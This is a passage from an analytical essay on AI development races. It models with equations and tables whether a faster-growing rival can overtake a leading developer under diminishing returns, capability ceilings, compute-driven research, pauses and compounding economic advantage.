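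The kind of limit that replaces the infinity decides whether the rival growing at 0.4 really never catches up. Suppose first that the rival remains 1.6 times as fast as the leader at every level of capability, however high. It needs 2.5 years to reach the leader's starting point, and from there it covers each stretch in 62.5% of the time the leader took. The catch-up time is then

T = forward lag / (1 − k_L/k_R) = 2.5 / 0.375 = 6.7 years

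This formula works for any shared growth curve, as long as the leader's level is still finite when the rival would catch up. Under the pure growth law, the leader's level becomes infinite in year four, so the rival never catches up. If growth has a finite limit, the rival passes the leader in year 6.7. The limit means the rival is delayed by a few years instead of forever, though the leader would hold an enormous advantage for part of that time.

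Suppose instead that physical constraints stop either side from doubling more than once a month. The leader reaches this speed first and the rival a year later. From then on they grow equally fast, and the leader stays about 10,000 times ahead.

But the two sides may not have the same speed limit. Safety tests that add a fixed time to every generation hardly matter when a generation takes a year, but they could take up most of a generation that lasts a month. If such tests held the leader to 12 doublings a year while the rival managed 16, the rival would catch up around year eight. By then the leader would have improved by a factor of more than 10^18, well beyond Davidson and Houlden's highest limit, so the leader would probably reach a ceiling on capability before the rival caught up.

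## What changes when further progress gets harder?

"Diminishing returns" can mean two things. Research can get harder as the easy ideas run out, so effective compute takes longer and longer to double. This makes the feedback exponent β negative and slows the growth of A. Alternatively, effective compute can keep doubling on schedule while each doubling adds less to what the system can do. In that case β doesn't change, but a given lead in A produces a smaller lead in capability.

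### When the easy ideas run out

Cunningham and colleagues review evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's two examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A developer that has already done these things can't gain from them again.

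β could be negative even though progress has been fast so far. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, about 700-fold by 2026. But leading developers also doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025, whereas the growth law with a fixed k assumes a developer adds no outside effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that harder research may slow progress only slightly if AI systems become useful researchers before progress stops. If they don't, and developers can no longer hire and build fast enough to compensate, growth will slow.

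Take β = −1/2. The growth law then has a simple solution, because the square root of A rises in a straight line, by k/2 each year. A leader with A = 4 and a growth rate of 0.5 has k = 0.5 · √4 = 1, so

leader's A after t years = (2 + 0.5t)²

A rival with A = 1 and the same k has a growth rate of 1.0, twice the leader's, and

rival's A after t years = (1 + 0.5t)²

The rival never catches up, because the two square roots always differ by 1. After two years the rival reaches 4, where the leader stands now, but the leader has moved on to 9. The lead ratio falls from 4 today to 2.25 after two years and 1.36 after ten, approaching 1 but never reaching it. The lag stays at two years, while the absolute gap widens from 3 units of effective compute today to 13 after ten years.

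If the rival's k is 20% higher, the square root of its A grows by 0.6 a year instead of 0.5. The gap of 1 between the two sides' square roots then shrinks by 0.1 a year, so the rival draws level after ten years, when both sides have an A of 49. The rival's present growth rate is 1.2, so the exponential formula would give ln 4 / (1.2 − 0.5), or about two years.

The table adds a rival with a k 20% lower than the leader's, which also grows faster than the leader today.

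| Rival's g now | Rival's k / leader's k | Lead ratio after 5 years | After 10 years | Exponential forecast of catch-up | Actual catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 years | never |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 years | 10 years |

The ratio of the leader's capability to that of the rival growing at 0.8 narrows for as long as the race lasts, but never falls below about 1.56. Even as the rival gains in relative capability, it falls further behind in time, and its forward lag doubles from 2.5 years to five in the first ten years.

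When β is negative, a rival catches up if its k is higher than the leader's, and otherwise it doesn't. In terms of growth rates, the condition is

g of the rival / g of the leader > H^(−β)

At β = −1/2 the right-hand side is the square root of H, so a rival facing a fourfold lead must grow more than twice as fast as the leader, and one facing a tenfold lead more than about 3.2 times as fast. A smaller growth advantage is no more than the rival would get just from being behind, and it shrinks as the rival advances.

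Fast growth from behind is therefore weak evidence that a rival will overtake the leader. A better test is to compare the rival's growth with the leader's when the leader was at the same level. Two years ago, the leader in this example had an A of 1 and was growing at 1.0. A rival that has an A of 1 today and grows at 1.0 is following the same path two years later, while one that grows at 1.2 is growing faster than the leader did.

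National economies give similar reasons for caution. Forethought notes that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century, when they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. But according to *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, periods of very fast national growth are usually short and end with growth falling back to the world average. Some of that may be chance, since an exceptional run is often followed by an ordinary one, but a forecast that extends the fast years will be too high either way.

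Harder research also changes the effect of the leader's precautions. If the leader and rival start with equal k and precautions then cut the leader's k by 10%, the rival needs 20 years to catch up. A one-year pause still shortens the leader's two-year lead by one year, as it would under steady growth.

When growth slows, the leader soon loses the dominance that Barak's argument requires, so this result would reassure only a leader that just needs to be ahead. The rival with the same k never passes the leader, but the leader's advantage over it drops below threefold after nine months and below twofold in less than three years.

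### When compute buys less performance

A lead in effective compute could also matter less because additional compute stops improving performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that both start with $1,000 to spend on training a model. One keeps the same budget, while the other increases its budget 3.57-fold every year, so its lead ratio in compute grows at the same rate. The paper argues that the two models nevertheless end up performing almost equally well.

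Their measure of performance is the loss, which says how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. The loss falls with effective training compute, C, according to a scaling law that researchers estimated from earlier models:

loss = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because human text is never completely predictable. The rest of the loss is avoidable, but halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) concludes that developers who want steady improvement must keep making their systems more efficient.

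Three factors raise effective compute each year in the comparison.

- Better hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.
- The big spender's growing budget multiplies its compute by a further 3.57. Gundlach and colleagues get this number by dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the hardware factor.

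The fixed-budget developer benefits from hardware and algorithms, so its effective compute grows by 1.4 · 2.8, or 3.9-fold, each year. The big spender's grows 14-fold. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations, which leaves an avoidable loss of 0.85. The difference between the two models is then

loss gap after t years = 0.85 · [3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero. The big spender's avoidable loss falls by 34% a year and the other developer's by 19%. At first this opens a gap, but the big spender soon has little avoidable loss left to remove, and then the slower developer closes in. The gap peaks at

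peak time = ln[ln(g_h · g_alg · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_alg)] / (α · ln g_i)

where g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, and α is the exponent 0.155. (These are multiples per year, unlike the growth rate g used elsewhere.) The logarithm of 14 is 2.64 and that of 3.9 is 1.37, so the numerator is ln(2.64/1.37) = 0.66. The denominator is 0.155 · 1.27 = 0.197. The result is about 3.3 years.

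| Years | Big spender's compute / fixed-budget developer's | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

A loss gap of 0.20 means the better model gives the correct next piece of text about 22% more probability, on average. By year 20, that advantage is about 1%, even though the big spender has over 100 billion times the compute.

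The gap takes the same time to peak whatever the starting budget, but the budget determines the year from which to count. A budget of $1,000 was state of the art in 2017, so the gap for developers starting with that budget would have peaked around 2020. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, which puts the peak for that budget in the early to middle 2020s. The time to peak does depend on the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 gives a peak after about nine years. If the big spender stops increasing its budget after five years, the loss gap hardly changes, because by then extra compute barely reduces the loss.

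In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, the developer that is ahead also grows faster. When the rival grows faster, the leader's advantage in loss disappears sooner. For example, if the leader triples its effective compute each year and starts with ten times as much as a rival that quadruples its own, the rival's avoidable loss is 43% higher than the leader's at the start. After four years, halfway to when the rival catches up, the leader still has 3.2 times the rival's effective compute, but the loss gap is less than a quarter of its original size.

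Customers don't choose an AI model by its loss, so Gundlach and colleagues repeat the exercise with MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as the loss falls, so the two models' scores differ little at first, then a lot, and then converge. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the big spender's advantage lasts longer. Its maximum advantage is smaller, but only because the fitted curve levels off at 80%, which limits the probability of five correct answers in a row to 0.8^5, or 33%.

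A third version concerns people who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running costs fall ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Training a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute, because it also needs more data. On these assumptions, the training compute of the model the user can afford rises about 230-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the best models. The gap soon falls to zero because the user can run the best model available.

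The argument depends on models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these can acquire skills beyond imitation. They also note that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little text involves elementary arithmetic, so a model that has learned its rules may have nearly the same loss as one that hasn't. And in a contest, each side looks for situations that the other handles badly, so small differences can decide who wins.

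With those reservations, they describe a "governance window" in which large developers are far ahead. A safe organisation that invested heavily would have powerful systems well before everyone else, and could use the lead time for safety research. Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

If extra compute yields less progress, A can also grow more slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If spending on that scale did not bring in enough revenue, companies might cut it sharply. The leader would face this choice first, because its next improvement costs more than the rival's.

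### Which measures converge

Calculations based on loss would be misleading if loss were the wrong measure of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson took up this problem a year later with two colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They again compare two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates, this time to find which measures show their performance converging. They consider any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between the two developers shrinks to zero for every pair of growth rates and every starting level, and "mighty" otherwise.

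Every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' scores rise towards some highest value, so the difference between them vanishes. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof of this second result needs a further condition, that the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

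The double logarithm comes from exponential growth in compute. Under such growth, log C rises linearly, and the ratio between the two developers' values of log C settles at a constant, which is 1.93 with Gundlach and colleagues' growth factors. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of 0.66. A measure that grows at the same rate as log log C therefore shows a permanent gap of fixed size, and one that grows faster shows a gap that widens without limit. Hardly any unbounded measure grows slowly enough to be meek, since raising compute from 10^20 to 10^40 operations adds only 0.69 to log log C.

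The same progress can look small or large depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with time horizons at a 50% success rate. In their example, the best systems' horizon doubles every seven months. A developer with a fixed budget matches those systems in March 2023, when OpenAI releases GPT-4, and then progresses 55% as fast. Their equations give the following values.

| | 5 years after GPT-4 | 10 years after GPT-4 |
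|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, best systems | 96% | almost 100% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 69% | 97% |
| Time horizon, best systems | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |

Between the two dates, the gap in success on one-hour tasks falls from 26 percentage points to less than three, while the ratio between the time horizons rises from about 15 to more than 200. Someone who needs a one-hour job done will eventually see no reason to pay for the best system, but the systems will differ greatly on a project that would take a person seven years.

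Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as an illustration, and their theorems describe the long run. A gap on a bounded measure normally widens before it narrows, as the loss gap did, and the widening may last for years. Private discoveries could also hold back the developer with less money, although the two developers still converge eventually if some progress is shared.

The right measure of a cautious leader's lead depends on what it fears from the rival. Some harms require only a fixed level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues mention helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, or guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. The rival reaches that level one forward lag after the leader does, and the leader's later progress does not extend that time unless the leader uses it to build defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown likewise expect falling costs to spread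 any given capability to more developers, even if the largest investors keep reaching new capabilities first.

A direct contest between the two sides is different, and games show why. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the win rate against humans no longer separates a good chess program from a better one. The better one may still beat the good one regularly. Researchers can score players by a strength, γ, such that player 1 beats player 2 with probability

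γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

In several board games, strength (γ) has risen as a power of training compute, so it is a useful measure if it has no upper limit. Suppose, for simplicity, that strength is proportional to A. A leader with a fourfold lead would then win 80% of contests against its rival. In the example where research gets harder and both sides have the same k, the lead ratio falls to 1.36 after ten years, and the leader would win only 58%. These win rates don't depend on how well either side does against people.

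The choice of measure also determines how much the catch-up time matters. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the developer already ahead grows faster, which describes the faster rival once it has caught up. If the measure has an upper limit and both sides are close to it by then, little changes when the rival passes the leader. If the measure has no limit, the rival's lead grows forever from that day.

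### When there is a ceiling

Suppose effective compute has a maximum because chips and algorithms can no longer be improved. The leader reaches that maximum first and can't go beyond it, so the rival catches up.

Return to the leader that triples each year and starts ten times ahead of a rival that quadruples. Without a ceiling, the rival catches up in 8.0 years. With a ceiling at 100 times the leader's present level,

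leader arrives after ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years

rival arrives after ln 1000 / ln 4 = 5.0 years

The leader is still three times ahead when it reaches the ceiling, but its lead lasts only another ten months, which is the forward lag at that point.

A ceiling affects the catch-up time only if the leader reaches it before the rival would have caught up. In this example, the leader improves more than 6,000-fold in eight years, so a ceiling higher than that has no effect. The lowest limit to software that Davidson and Houlden consider is a millionfold improvement, which the leader would not reach before the rival caught up.

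With a ceiling, the rival catches up even if it grows no faster than the leader. It reaches the ceiling after 6.3 years if it triples each year, like the leader, and after ten years if it doubles. Under steady growth, it would have stayed behind forever in both cases. The rival also catches up in the example where research gets harder and both sides have the same k. The leader's two-year lead was permanent there, but if there is a ceiling, the rival reaches it two years after the leader does.

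A ceiling removes even the protection that accelerating growth gave the leader. In the example with β = 1/2, the rival growing at 0.4 would reach a very high ceiling around year five, only a year after the leader. Whether the leader stays safe after that depends on what it does during the year in between.

Individual parts of an AI system can have their own limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double their speed. AI might improve such parts very quickly, producing a spurt of progress that ends as the parts approach their limits. A rival that has its spurt later than the leader would look like the faster developer for a while, even if it was heading for the same limits.

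A ceiling on progress is hard to detect in advance from a trend. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of the leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so on this fit time horizons could at most double from their level on that date. The curve fitted the existing data better than an exponential one, but Ge and colleagues warned that the comparison was not like for like and that they were not making a rigorous forecast. They aimed to show that the data could support either view.

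Later evidence counts against a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were still rising fast and were becoming harder to measure. If the leader has outgrown the available tests, its scores will stop rising and the rival will seem to be catching up, even while the leader is still improving.

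## Can more compute make up for slower improvement?

A leader with more chips can use some of them for research and improve faster than its methods alone would allow. Extra compute therefore multiplies effective compute, A, directly and also speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The direct effect of more compute is large on its own. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold. On these figures, extra compute accounts for 47% to 70% of the doublings in A.

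### From compute to research speed

At a given level of software, the improvement coefficient depends on research compute as follows:

k = methods · (research compute)^λ

"Methods" stands for everything else that affects k, including skill and skipped tests. If λ = 1/2, as Gan assumes, ten times the research compute makes research √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If both developers devote the same share of their compute to research, a leader with ten times the compute can therefore do research as fast as a rival whose methods are 3.2 times as productive.

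A rival with still better methods will gain on the leader, but perhaps slowly. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute, the rival's methods are four times as productive, both start with equally good software, and neither adds chips. If growth is steady and the leader's software doubles every year, the rival's improves 2.4-fold a year, and the rival takes 12.5 years to catch up. If compute had no effect on the pace of research, the rival's software would improve 16-fold a year and it would catch up in 13 months.

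### How much research the leader can give up

A cautious leader may not want to spend as much of its compute on capability research as the rival does. It keeps pace if the two values of k are equal, which requires

leader's share / rival's share = (rival's methods / leader's methods)^(1/λ) / (leader's compute / rival's compute)

When λ = 1/2, a leader with ten times the rival's compute needs 1.5² / 10, or 22.5%, of the rival's share if the rival's methods are 1.5 times as productive. If they are three times as productive, the leader needs 3² / 10, or 90%.

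In Gan's scenario, a lab spends half its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. If the rival does this and its methods are 1.5 times as productive as the leader's, the leader needs 11% of its own compute for capability research. If the leader also spends 45% on serving customers, it has 44% left for safety research, which is more than four times the rival's total compute. If the rival's methods were three times as productive, the leader would need 45% for capability research and, with the same share for customers, would have 10% left for safety. These shares assume that the rival copies nothing from the leader.

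A smaller compute advantage can offset only a much smaller gap in productivity. With twice the rival's compute, the leader can keep up if the rival's methods are at most 1.4 times as productive as its own. If they are 1.5 times as productive, the leader can keep pace only by devoting a larger share of its compute to capability research than the rival does.

The value of λ matters most when the rival's methods are much better. The table shows how the required share changes for a leader with ten times the compute.

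| λ | Research speed from 10 times the compute | Share needed if rival's methods are 1.5 times as productive | Share needed if they are 3 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 39% of rival's share | 389% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 22.5% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 20% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 15% | 30% |

At λ = 0.3, a leader facing the more productive rival could keep pace only if the rival spent about a quarter of its compute or less on research.

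### What is known about λ

There is little evidence on the value of λ. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, λ is 0.3 in the formula behind their simulation and 0.5 in the one they use to estimate the initial speed-up from automation. The values differ because the first formula applies the penalty for duplicated work to all research inputs, while the second applies it only to researchers. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on the size of this penalty. They also cite a survey in which AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. Taken literally, this implies a λ of only about 0.2.

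Company spending gives another way to estimate λ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest were all compute, a 1% increase in compute would raise research effort by two-thirds of a percent. Applying Davidson and Houlden's median penalty for duplicated work, an exponent of 0.6, gives λ = 0.4. But a company racing to buy scarce chips may not divide its budget efficiently.

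λ also needn't be constant. If a developer has plenty of chips and too few people to design experiments, more chips will help little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if one input can readily stand in for the other and below 1 if a shortage of either holds back research.

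Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could readily make up for a lack of compute. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would be useless without more experiments. They had only 27 observations and did not know which version was right. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates as long as it is constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

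If the second version is right, the leader may have to choose between training larger models and doing faster research. Suppose it has ten times the rival's chips and trains models ten times as large. Each full-scale experiment then takes ten times as much compute, so the leader can run no more of them than the rival can. To do faster research with its extra compute, it would have to keep its models smaller than its chips allow.

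Automation should make a lead in compute more valuable. Once AI does the research, the same chips run both the researchers and the experiments. This raises λ from 0.3 to 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation formula, at their median values. The effect could be even larger if experiments are the bottleneck. The 30-fold limit on the speed of software progress in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* falls to about sixfold if the elasticity is 0.7, as it is for labour and capital in American manufacturing. This limit is proportional to compute, so a leader with ten times its rival's chips would have a limit ten times as high.

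Better judgement about which experiments to run can substitute for compute. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this judgement in AI systems and expresses it as a compute multiplier, which measures how much more a system gets from each unit of experimental compute. Among recent models, the multiplier doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the same held in frontier research, a leader whose AI scored 4.6 points higher than its rival's would get twice as much from each experimental chip. But the test tasks ran on a single chip and gave quick, clear results, so the multiplier may be different in frontier research.

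### When research gets harder

The break-even share tells the leader how to match the rival's speed from the same level of software. If it spends less, it falls behind, but not necessarily without limit. In the semi-endogenous model, the growth rate of software is

methods · (research compute)^λ / S^d

where S is again the level of software and d the exponent for how much harder improvements get. If compute keeps growing at a steady rate, software settles at the pace that keeps this fraction constant, which is λ/d times the growth rate of compute.

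The developer's methods and research share affect how good its software is at any given time, but not this eventual growth rate. If λ and d are both 1/2, a leader that permanently halves its research share ends up with software half as good as it would otherwise have, but improving just as fast. A rival whose methods are 1.5 times as productive as the leader's ends up with software 2.25 times as good as it would have with the leader's methods.

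A leader with more compute is in a much stronger position if research gets harder. Suppose it has ten times as much compute as its rival, both sides' compute grows at the same rate, and they spend the same share on research. With equal methods, the leader's software would eventually be ten times as good, giving it a hundredfold lead in A. To overcome that lead, the rival would need methods more than ten times as productive, compared with 3.2 times if research did not get harder.

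These values are plausible for the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues use the rough estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, as they would if λ = d and research effort came mainly from compute. But the calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research. As AI does more of the research and β rises towards zero, the productivity the rival needs falls back towards 3.2 times the leader's.

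### When the rival's compute grows faster

A leader that starts with ten times its rival's compute may not keep that advantage. If the leader's compute triples each year while the rival's quadruples, the ratio of their compute falls by a quarter annually. If the rival's methods are 1.5 times as productive, the research share the leader needs at λ = 1/2 rises as follows.

| Years from now | Leader's compute / rival's | Leader's research share needed to keep pace |
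|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22.5% of rival's share |
| 2 | 5.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 71% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 126% |

For 5.2 years, the leader can keep pace while spending a smaller share than the rival. If the rival's methods are three times as productive, this period falls to four months.

Faster compute growth also helps the rival twice. With λ = d, each side's software eventually improves as fast as its compute grows. The leader's A then rises ninefold a year and the rival's 16-fold, so the lead ratio falls by 44% a year instead of 25%. If the leader starts with ten times the compute and software ten times as good, its lead in A is a hundredfold. That lead lasts only eight years, the same as its lead in compute.

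How quickly a rival can add compute depends partly on whether it has to build data centres or can rent them. Epoch AI notes that very large data centres usually take years to build. Crusoe planned to expand its Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction, while Meta's larger Hyperion project was expected to take four to five years. But a rival that starts far behind may not need to build. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's labs and Meta's together probably used less than half. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would have had little more than 1% of the world's supply. It could have grown tenfold by outbidding other users for existing chips, if it had the money and the owners were willing to sell.

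### A pause while compute keeps growing

Under steady growth with a fixed k, a one-year pause puts the leader permanently one year behind schedule. If it keeps adding chips during the pause, it can recover much of that time, because it resumes with more research compute than it had when it stopped.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. With λ = 1/2, the research speed it supports doubles every year. Without a pause, the total research effort by year t is proportional to 2^t − 1. If the leader does no research in the first year, its total by a later time t′ is proportional to 2^t′ − 2. It reaches the same milestone when these are equal:

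2^t′ = 2^t + 1

| Milestone due after | Leader reaches it after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.0 years | 12 months |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 7 months |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 3 years | 3.2 years | 2 months |

This holds whether AI progress speeds itself up or gets harder, since both effects depend on the level the leader has reached and not on the date. A lower λ slows the recovery. At λ = 0.3, a milestone due after two years still arrives almost six months late.

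The leader can still lose first place for a time. Suppose a rival reaches every milestone six months after the leader would have reached it without pausing. The rival passes the halted leader six months into the pause. The leader resumes after 12 months with far more compute than before, but doesn't regain first place until month 21. The rival has been ahead for 15 months, which may be long enough for it to do whatever the leader was trying to prevent.

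A leader could instead accept the full delay and use its extra compute for something else. Gan shows that a lab starting a year late, when its compute has quadrupled, can follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. The three eighths this frees up could go to safety research without further delay. All of this requires the leader to keep buying chips during the pause, when it has no new models to sell.

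### Do resources compound?

A leader could also use its advantage to gain more resources. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which improve the AI further. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, modelled this process for two competing economic blocs.

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: Q for the quality of their AI, D for how widely they deploy it, and W for their hardware. Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means they are equal. In simplified notation,

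dQ/dt = a_Q · Q + u · (the smaller of D and W)

dD/dt = v · Q + a_D · D − b · (D − W, if positive)

dW/dt = i · Y + a_W · W

Each equation also has a term for the leader's initial head start, which fades over time. The coefficients have the following meanings.

- a_Q, a_D and a_W describe how each gap feeds back on itself. A negative value means the gap tends to close, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. A positive a_Q means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI further.
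- u is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and v is how much better AI increases its use.
- b is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment.
- i is how much of the income gap, Y, turns into additional hardware. In the simplest version, Y is the sum of Q and D.

Sytsma identifies two ways in which the gaps can keep widening even if each would close by itself. When hardware is plentiful, the leader can benefit from a "flywheel": deployment improves its AI, and better AI leads to more deployment. The gaps then widen if

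u · v > a_Q · a_D

The left side is the strength of this loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces closing the two gaps. When hardware is scarce, income can have a similar effect by paying for more chips. The condition becomes

u · i > a_Q · (a_W + i)

In one of Sytsma's examples, a shortage of hardware keeps the gaps from running away. The example sets both a_Q and a_D to −0.15, u to 0.2 and v to 0.4. The flywheel condition holds easily, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225, so the gaps would widen if hardware were unlimited. But with a_W = −0.15 and i = 0.05, the second condition fails (0.010 against 0.015).

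Because nobody knows the true coefficients, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. Depending on these settings, the gaps closed in 20–24% of runs, and in 39–62% the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gaps widened slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was 14.5 years when AI improvement did not reinforce itself and about 10 years when it did, with some of the self-reinforcing runs taking only three.

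These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for a_Q, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of draws from this range are positive, and in this model a positive a_Q is normally enough to make the gaps widen. A hundredfold gap appeared in 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive a_Q (1,942 runs) and in about 5% of the other 1,500 (82 runs). Sytsma based the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could accelerate software progress. To get from those estimates to 0.50, Sytsma also assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up persists after the follower has copied what it can.

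The model also lacks a rival that is permanently better at improving. One can add such a rival by subtracting a constant from the first equation. For a rival that quadruples each year against a leader that triples, the constant is 0.288. If we ignore deployment, the quality gap then widens only if

Q > 0.288 / a_Q

With a_Q = 0.1, the rival will eventually pass the leader unless the leader's AI starts about 18 times as good as the rival's. With a_Q = 0.5, a 1.8-fold lead is enough. If a_Q is zero or negative, no lead is large enough unless deployment and hardware provide the missing feedback.

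A lead that comes from reinvested income is also easier for a rival to undo than one that comes from self-reinforcing AI improvement. Sytsma tested a strong "denial" policy in which the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research once the leader is five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the policy prevented it in 93% of those without self-reinforcing AI improvement, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier helped in both cases.

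Sytsma assumes that AI does what its operators intend, and leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control. The model therefore doesn't count the harm that the leader might avoid by being careful or that the rival might suffer by being reckless. It also has no trade between the blocs, and it measures dominance by income, which may not translate into military or political power.

### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

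Trade is central to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces still more output. Growth may then accelerate, which favours the largest economy. That economy could eventually account for more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

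Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade with one another grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

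A larger bloc is not necessarily self-sufficient, since making advanced chips, for example, depends on firms in many countries. In Davidson's illustration, suddenly ending trade cuts everyone's output to a third, but the larger bloc still has more than half of what remains. It could threaten to end trade to negotiate better terms, or it could separate gradually. If output were doubling every year or faster, growth would soon make up the loss.

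The threshold of one half assumes that both sides are equally good at growing. Under the growth law with β = 1, which Davidson uses, a smaller bloc overtakes a larger one if the ratio of its k to the larger bloc's k exceeds the ratio of the larger bloc's size to its own. A cautious bloc with 60% of world output is 1.5 times as large as the rest of the world, so it stays ahead only if the rest's k is less than 1.5 times its own. If the rest's k were twice its own, the cautious bloc would need more than two thirds of world output to stay ahead.

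Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection than trade, because others can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Epoch AI adds that just learning that a breakthrough is possible can prompt other labs to reproduce it. The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build robots and other machines, and much of the new industry would grow up abroad. A government could ban such sales, but it would give up a great deal of income.

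A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow the rest for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members could combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It is unclear whether any country would make that effort. The most likely route is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips.

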